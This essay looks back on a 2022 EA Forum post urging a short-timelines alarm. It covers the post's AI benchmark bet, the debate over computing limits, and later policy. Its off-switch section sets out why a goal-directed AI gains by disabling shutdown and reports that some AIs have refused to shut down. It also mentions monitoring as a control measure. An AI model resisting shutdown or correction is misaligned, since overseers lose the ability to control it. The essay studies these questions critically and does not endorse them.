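The Olympiad is the clearest case. In July 2025, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems and earned 35 points, enough for a gold medal. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the Olympiad's coordinators graded the answers by the criteria they use for students. The company's systems had reached the silver standard the year before, with 28 points. The 2025 problems were new, so there is little reason to worry that the model had seen them in its training data.

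MATH is nearly as clear. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported a score of 94.8% for o1, with one attempt per problem. The model wrote out its reasoning, and the announcement mentions no calculator. An opponent could still have disputed the result, because *HARP* (2024), a paper introducing a harder mathematics test, notes that o1's figure is for only 500 of the test's problems, a selection known as MATH-500. If those 500 are a fair sample, the standard error is about one percentage point, and a score below 90% on the full test would be very unlikely. By January 2026, three later models had scored 96% or more on Vals AI's *MATH 500*, and the company had stopped running the test on new models because scores had levelled off near the top.

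Some readers suspected that models had seen the MATH problems in training, which would have counted as cheating under the bet. One cited a 2024 paper in which scores dropped when researchers changed the numbers in the problems. Another replied that awkward numbers make a problem harder for people too, and that the leading American models had shown little sign of memorisation on a new set of simpler problems. The suspicion has some basis, but it is a weak reason to reject a score so far above the threshold.

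The bet's terms make MMLU harder to win than it looks. o1 averaged over 90% and beat OpenAI's previous model in 54 of the 57 subjects, but OpenAI's announcement shows scores for only seven of them. Developers' own figures can also overstate a model's performance. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, tested models on every subject with the same prompts wherever possible, and GPT-4 averaged 82.4%, compared with the 86.4% OpenAI had reported.

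Errors in the test itself cause a worse problem. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, and reports errors in 57% of the virology questions examined. A model that answers correctly will lose marks wherever the answer key is wrong. A model that reproduces the key's mistakes has quite possibly trained on it, and the bet would exclude that result. Scoring above 80% in virology fairly may therefore be close to impossible, and nobody in the 2022 discussion seems to have noticed this.

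On APPS, Barnett's odd possibility partly came true. OpenAI tested o1's programming on Codeforces contests, where it ranked in the 89th percentile of human competitors, and on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, but gave no APPS score. Today's models could probably reach 80%, but the bet's terms require a public document, and developers have little reason to produce one for a test with known flaws.

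The training condition required both a minimum number of operations and a cost of $1 billion, and no known run has come close to the number of operations. The largest known run as of July 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 according to Epoch AI, or 1/2,000 of the requirement. It came closer on cost. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and cost about $490 million, at roughly $2 an hour. The bet specified the lowest price among Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which could be higher. That price would have to exceed $4 an hour for the cost to reach $1 billion, and a little more after adjusting for inflation since 2022.

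Epoch AI estimates that one large OpenAI training run used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Those ranges imply a cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion. The top figure is very unlikely, because all three inputs would have to be at the high end of their ranges, and because Epoch AI estimates a total of only about $500 million for the final training runs of all the models OpenAI released from its 2024 computing.

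It is less certain whether any single training run had passed $1 billion in 2026. In July, Poleg's *The price of the frontier* still put the most expensive known run in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Its figures count hardware wear and energy, which often come to less than cloud prices, and they cover only some models. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. That is its total spending, not the cost of one run, but with budgets this large it would be unsurprising if some company had spent over $1 billion on a run without publishing the figure.

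### What losing the bet says about the forecast

Under the written terms, Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost the 2026 bet five months before its deadline, with only the minimum two events having occurred. If an arbiter had rejected the 500-problem version of MATH, only one event would have counted and the pair would have won. The two mathematics results also decide the 2030 bet, since it used the same list.

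Readers on both sides misjudged the list. One, who worked with robots, predicted that AI would not pass the MMLU, MATH, APPS or Olympiad thresholds even by 2030, while another expected all seven events by 2024. Not Relevant did better, although the two tests the author had thought likely are the ones that remain unproven, mostly because of how people wrote and used them. The mathematics tests were the author's next choices. The two physical tasks have lagged, as the author said they could in a world with dangerous AI.

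The more likely two events were without short timelines, the less the loss should raise anyone's confidence in the forecast. Suppose someone gave the post's scenario a 30% chance and thought it would bring two events by 2026 with 90% probability. If two events had a 50% chance without short timelines, the loss raises the 30% to about 44%. But Barnett's retrospective suggests that existing trends already pointed to a loss, and if that chance was 80%, the 30% rises only to about 33%. A win for the offerers would have been more informative, cutting the 30% to about 8% if the chance was 50%.

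Barnett and Besiroglu had picked a test that could provide strong evidence against the short-timelines hypothesis but not for it. The bet's failure to disprove the hypothesis was therefore not enough reason for Barnett to accept it, though one reader argued in 2023 that he should.

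## The call for an alarm: its reasons, the objections and what followed

The bet was only about how soon AI would reach seven milestones, from test scores to washing dishes. Most of *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* is instead about why such AI would be dangerous and what people should do about it.

### The off-switch argument

An AI that pursues a goal can usually achieve it only while it is running. Suppose it would succeed with probability p if left alone, and people will turn it off first with probability q. Then:

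chance of success with a working off switch = p × (1 − q)

chance of success without one = p

Disabling the switch gains the system p × q, whatever its goal is, unless the goal involves being shut down. Not Relevant made the same point in words, and added that nobody knows how to build a system that accomplishes goals but will let people turn it off. An earlier version said researchers had tried for decades "with no success", while the current one says only that none of them think they have succeeded yet.

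The author argued that every invention has needed trial and error, but developers can't learn from their mistakes with a system they can't switch off. An AI with internet access could copy itself widely, so developers would have to give it exactly the right goal the first time. Most AI researchers had not thought about this because they did not believe in AGI. The author concluded that somebody would probably build such a system anyway, and that getting every AI expert to think the problem through was the most important thing anyone could do.

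The argument fails if p × q is no larger than what the system would lose by resisting shutdown. It also fails if the system doesn't know that the switch exists or doesn't plan far enough ahead for it to matter. One commenter pointed out that DeepMind's AlphaZero has the goal of winning at Go, in some sense, but does not resist being turned off, and expected the same of a much stronger version. The commenter gwern replied that AlphaZero plans inside a simulator with fixed rules, where interruptions don't exist. Its successor MuZero learns its own model of the game, and interrupted games could become part of that model. Even deleting those games might not help, because a cautious system could treat whatever leads to an interruption as an unknown risk and avoid it.

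Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, wondered whether developers could solve the problem by training a language model on statements such as "If (authorized) humans want to turn me off, I should turn off." Dai thought this very risky, but put the chance of getting "lucky" that way at perhaps 20%. Another commenter objected that learning how people use the word "should" gives a system no motive to act on it, and that at best the system would repeat the sentence while killing everyone.

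O'Gara sided with Dai and called current language models "100% corrigible", meaning that people could correct them or switch them off. O'Gara argued that the models only predicted text, while the off-switch problem was about agents with goals. O'Gara also said that most work on the problem was theoretical, and wanted to see an experiment in which an agent trained by reinforcement learning resisted being switched off.

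The author thought Dai's proposal was "not the worst idea in the world" and that it might make roughly human-level AI safe in controlled conditions. But if someone then retrained the whole model by reinforcement learning, the words could lose their meaning, which would remove the protection. Developers have since made that kind of training central to their models, so O'Gara's reassurance applies much better to the systems of 2022 than to current ones. According to *What to Do About AGI*, some AIs have now refused to shut down, though not reliably enough to pose a serious threat.

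### Persuading researchers, then limiting computing power

The post asked EA to supply people for a campaign among AI experts to get the use of computing power restricted. The campaign would try to reach nearly all the major labs, including those in China. Most of the reasoning is in the comments. The author thought that the American and Chinese governments made policy on the advice of their experts, and that experts mostly changed their minds when their colleagues did. In the author's view, if both governments and a few others took the danger seriously, chips would be very hard to get anywhere else. Amazon's cloud business could also refuse to rent out processors until someone had checked the customer's code.

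When Jalex Stark, another commenter, asked for a concrete proposal, the author suggested monitoring the supply chain to prevent very large concentrations of computing power, supported by mass education of experts and a strong stigma like the one against biological experiments on humans. The author thought these measures would gain "a decade easily". This was more of a plan than the post contained, but the author didn't specify how much computing power would be too much, or what anyone should do first apart from talking to experts.

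One critic thought it was far too late for top-down regulation, because the world lacked the institutions for it. The critic preferred to develop practical safety methods and take them to the leading labs. The author replied that some capable labs would not even agree to a meeting, and asked whom one would call at BAAI, an AI institute in Beijing.

The plan also depended on researchers' concern turning into government action. *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* defines a risk awareness moment as a point after which the relevant audiences are worried enough for extreme measures to become possible, though not inevitable. The relevant audience is people in the labs for measures that labs take themselves, but particular officials, and perhaps the public, for government measures. Limits on computing power would mostly need governments, so the plan could have won over researchers and still failed at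 the harder task of getting governments to act.

### Would states hold back?

Several readers doubted that rival superpowers would give up something as valuable as AGI. The author answered that defecting brought no reward, because an AGI that nobody could control would also kill whoever built it, and that anyone who saw a reward was mistaken about the facts. One reader replied that the reward lay in systems just short of AGI, which could greatly speed up a country's science and strengthen its military. The author agreed that nobody would give those up, and hoped only to stop people from building systems that they themselves thought might kill them.

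Stark asked how anyone would know where that line was, and what would change, since countries would be competing to deploy more and more capable systems and large institutions already preferred not to kill themselves. The author said that these institutions were mostly unaware of the danger and would want to work out where the line was for themselves once they understood it. This answer relies heavily on a line that nobody had defined.

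Stark then asked whether the task was easier or harder than nuclear disarmament. The author saw an important difference, because a country that disarms can die when another country cheats, but with AGI the cheater dies too. Stark pointed out that people who launch nuclear weapons also die, and that the world still worries about nuclear war. The author thought people worried much less than in the 1960s, and that they now mostly feared escalation. The author saw no equivalent to escalation when someone is deciding whether to destroy themselves.

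Jeff Rose argued that even a record as good as nuclear non-proliferation would be a failure. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, including at least four that supporters of the non-proliferation regime would have liked to stop. The author replied that eight of the nine have never used one, and that none has used one since the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. This doesn't answer Rose, who had already said that deploying AGI is itself the problem. A country can own a warhead for decades without using it, but the author had argued that nobody can turn off an AGI once it is running.

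The argument that defectors also die is strongest if death is nearly certain and everyone knows it. The philosopher Toby Ord, one of EA's founders, put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 10%. A government that accepted this figure and expected its rival to go ahead anyway would face much of the danger whether or not it joined the race, and joining might at least keep it from coming second. The author acknowledged part of this problem, conceding that the deterrent would weaken as researchers got closer to solving alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. Partial success in safety research could therefore make a race more tempting.

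### The objections to an alarm

The commenter close to EA's leaders feared that the movement would "spend our chips" on a complicated plot with no real chance of working, and might lose its ability to think carefully. The commenter offered to advocate for any strategy that seemed likely to work. The author accepted the criticism and now says in the apology that the post had no clearly defined goals.

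The author also partly accepted the objection about hasty regulation. Its proponent expected badly targeted bans and a shift of power from AI researchers to agencies that EA could not influence. The author called this "a real enough risk" and urged anyone planning a campaign to coordinate centrally. Another reader feared that people would hear that AI might soon transform civilisation, but not that it was very hard to control. The author agreed, but thought the sharpest people in AI already knew the first part and everyone else would learn it within a few years.

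Credibility was more disputed. The post says that crying wolf "isn't really a thing here", because even if no disaster came within three years, the changes would be big enough to vindicate anyone who had predicted them. A commenter called Jotto999 answered, "Crying wolf is always a thing." Jotto999 thought that large effects on society were very different from a 30% chance of catastrophe, and that in the vast majority of possible futures nothing catastrophic would happen soon. The author never conceded this point and left the original sentence in the post.

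The author was right that AI would be obviously important by 2025. It is harder to say whether an alarm would have damaged EA's credibility, because its leaders didn't sound one. The public warnings of 2023 are a better test. That summer, one EA Forum writer worried that these had been "too successful too soon", and imagined a 2028 in which they looked silly and leaders were harder to persuade a second time. A reader answered that even if transformative AI were 20 or 30 years away, AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033, and few people would think the warnings had been false. So far the reader's prediction looks better. But there is still a serious possibility, raised in another reply, that people who benefit from AI will conclude it is harmless.

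A commenter called Ofer objected that Karnofsky, the person the author had in mind, had a conflict of interest. Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, was president of the AI company Anthropic, and he had described himself in an interview as "as conflict-of-interest-y as I can be". Their household owned shares in Anthropic, which an alarm about AI companies would have affected. The author posted the retraction notice under Ofer's comment but didn't discuss the conflict. The conflict is a good reason not to rely on Karnofsky alone, though it doesn't show that his judgement would have been wrong.

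Evan Murphy agreed with the author about short timelines but drew the opposite conclusion. Murphy quoted Karnofsky's view that a faster takeoff with fewer competitors favours "very direct" work, such as research on alignment and attention to the culture of the leading labs. Murphy suggested lending the labs safety consultants or paying them to hire more safety researchers. Rachel Freedman replied that DeepMind and OpenAI already had such teams and were short of talented people, not money. The author posted the retraction notice here too and did not say whether direct work was better. Earlier, the author had argued that alignment research was so far behind that global coordination was necessary even if AGI was 15 years away.

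### What EA's leaders and governments did

Much of the advocacy the post called for happened within 14 months. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, asked labs in an open letter to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

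This counted against the theory that experts who understood the danger would hold back, since the same companies went on to build far more capable systems. Elon Musk is an especially clear example. When a commenter predicted that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg would respond to an alarm by calling for faster development, the author said that both could be convinced and that Musk already believed the argument. Musk signed the pause letter and founded an AI company in the same year. Signing a letter is weak evidence of what someone privately believes, but these were the people whose agreement the plan most needed.

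Governments also adopted thresholds for computing power, mainly to decide which models needed attention. President Biden's order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and since August 2025 developers of such models have had to assess and reduce the risks. Neither rule set a maximum, so neither would have forbidden the training run for Grok 4, which was above both thresholds.

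The closest thing to the author's demand is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which seems to cover AGI too, despite the bill's name. It would also pause advanced development until a new federal agency had set rules, and the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including "subverting shutdown commands". The bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements.

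Sanders's bill has not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Employees of several AI companies endorsed it. Trump had resisted calls for more oversight, which put him at odds with Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that technology executives were also urging the United Nations to act. "Not Relevant" had expected governments to follow the experts, and in Washington that has mostly not happened. Washington has not passed the hasty bans that people feared either, although a bill this broad shows why they were worried.

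EA's leaders mostly followed others in raising the alarm. Neither of the 2023 statements came from the funders and organisations that the post had addressed, though Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety. 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation, announced its main change on 20 March 2025, almost three years after the post (Bowerman, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, 2025). In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it called AGI by 2030 plausible and said that most of its staff would not have predicted this five years earlier. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so the change was in how much of its effort went to AI. It planned to explain the risks to more people, help them find jobs reducing those risks, and do little new research on other causes.

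80,000 Hours admitted that its bet might fail. One reader asked whether a plateau in AI progress would damage its credibility for years, the same objection Jotto999 had raised. Another suspected that this worry had been holding back EA's focus on AI all along. If so, the author was arguing against a worry that did affect the movement's decisions, justified or not.

Karnofsky, the post's preferred messenger, chose direct work. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, one of the companies that an alarm would be about (Fortune, 2025). His job, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, includes designing the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, Sarah Myers West describes the original policy as a promise to stop building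 tools that the company could not control. Anthropic has since weakened the policy. Karnofsky may well have had more influence there than he would have had by sounding an alarm, but competition evidently limits what direct work can achieve.

### Later judgements

Robi Rahman returned to the thread in 2023, after OpenAI let ChatGPT browse the internet and run code. Rahman thought that the alarm had been "entirely warranted" but that the proposed plan would not have helped. Another commenter said the post was only a little ahead of its time, and expected wider public campaigns to eclipse EA if its leaders stayed out.

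A commenter in 2025 went further, saying that the post had been right and its critics wrong. The commenter argued that Anthropic already had the first Claude when the post appeared, that ChatGPT came out a month after the retraction, and that EA would plausibly have done better to campaign openly on short timelines. Both dates are wrong. Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022, after the post, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, more than seven months after the retraction. Anthropic did have earlier chat assistants, and published a paper about them two days after the retraction, so the commenter was right that some people in the field knew more than the public, but that doesn't mean EA as a whole did. Someone replied that the forecast had been correct, but asked what concrete action the post had recommended.

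Yudkowsky's broader complaint about the same period is that Open Philanthropy and EA's Oxford researchers expected AGI too late and thought it too unlikely to be catastrophic, and that funding depended on these views. His main examples are Cotra's 2020 report, with a median about 30 years away, and a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk at around 5%. He does not accept Karnofsky's concession of a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 as a defence. He compares it to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance of serious flooding within the week.

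Yudkowsky asked for evidence against this and received some. One reply said that Ord's median in 2017 had been 15 years. Another described an exercise that year among eight staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle. These replies are strong evidence that he was wrong about what the Oxford researchers believed, but they don't settle his main question of whether anyone with such views had decided where substantial money went or what Open Philanthropy promoted in public.

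The lack of a plan remained a problem even for people who expected AGI soon. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, published in January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that AI could plausibly replace a top researcher at a leading lab by 2027. Hobbhahn was concerned about the lack of detailed public plans for this, and sketched one. It relied on technical measures inside the labs, such as keeping models' written reasoning honest and readable, and monitoring the models' actions.

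Readers of *What's the short timeline plan?* noticed that it assumed governments would not react in time. One wanted a second plan that relied mainly on government oversight. Another thought that public alarm and sudden government interest could briefly make a safety treaty between the United States and China possible, and that people should have a treaty ready. Hobbhahn welcomed the idea of a government-centered plan and asked for someone to write it.
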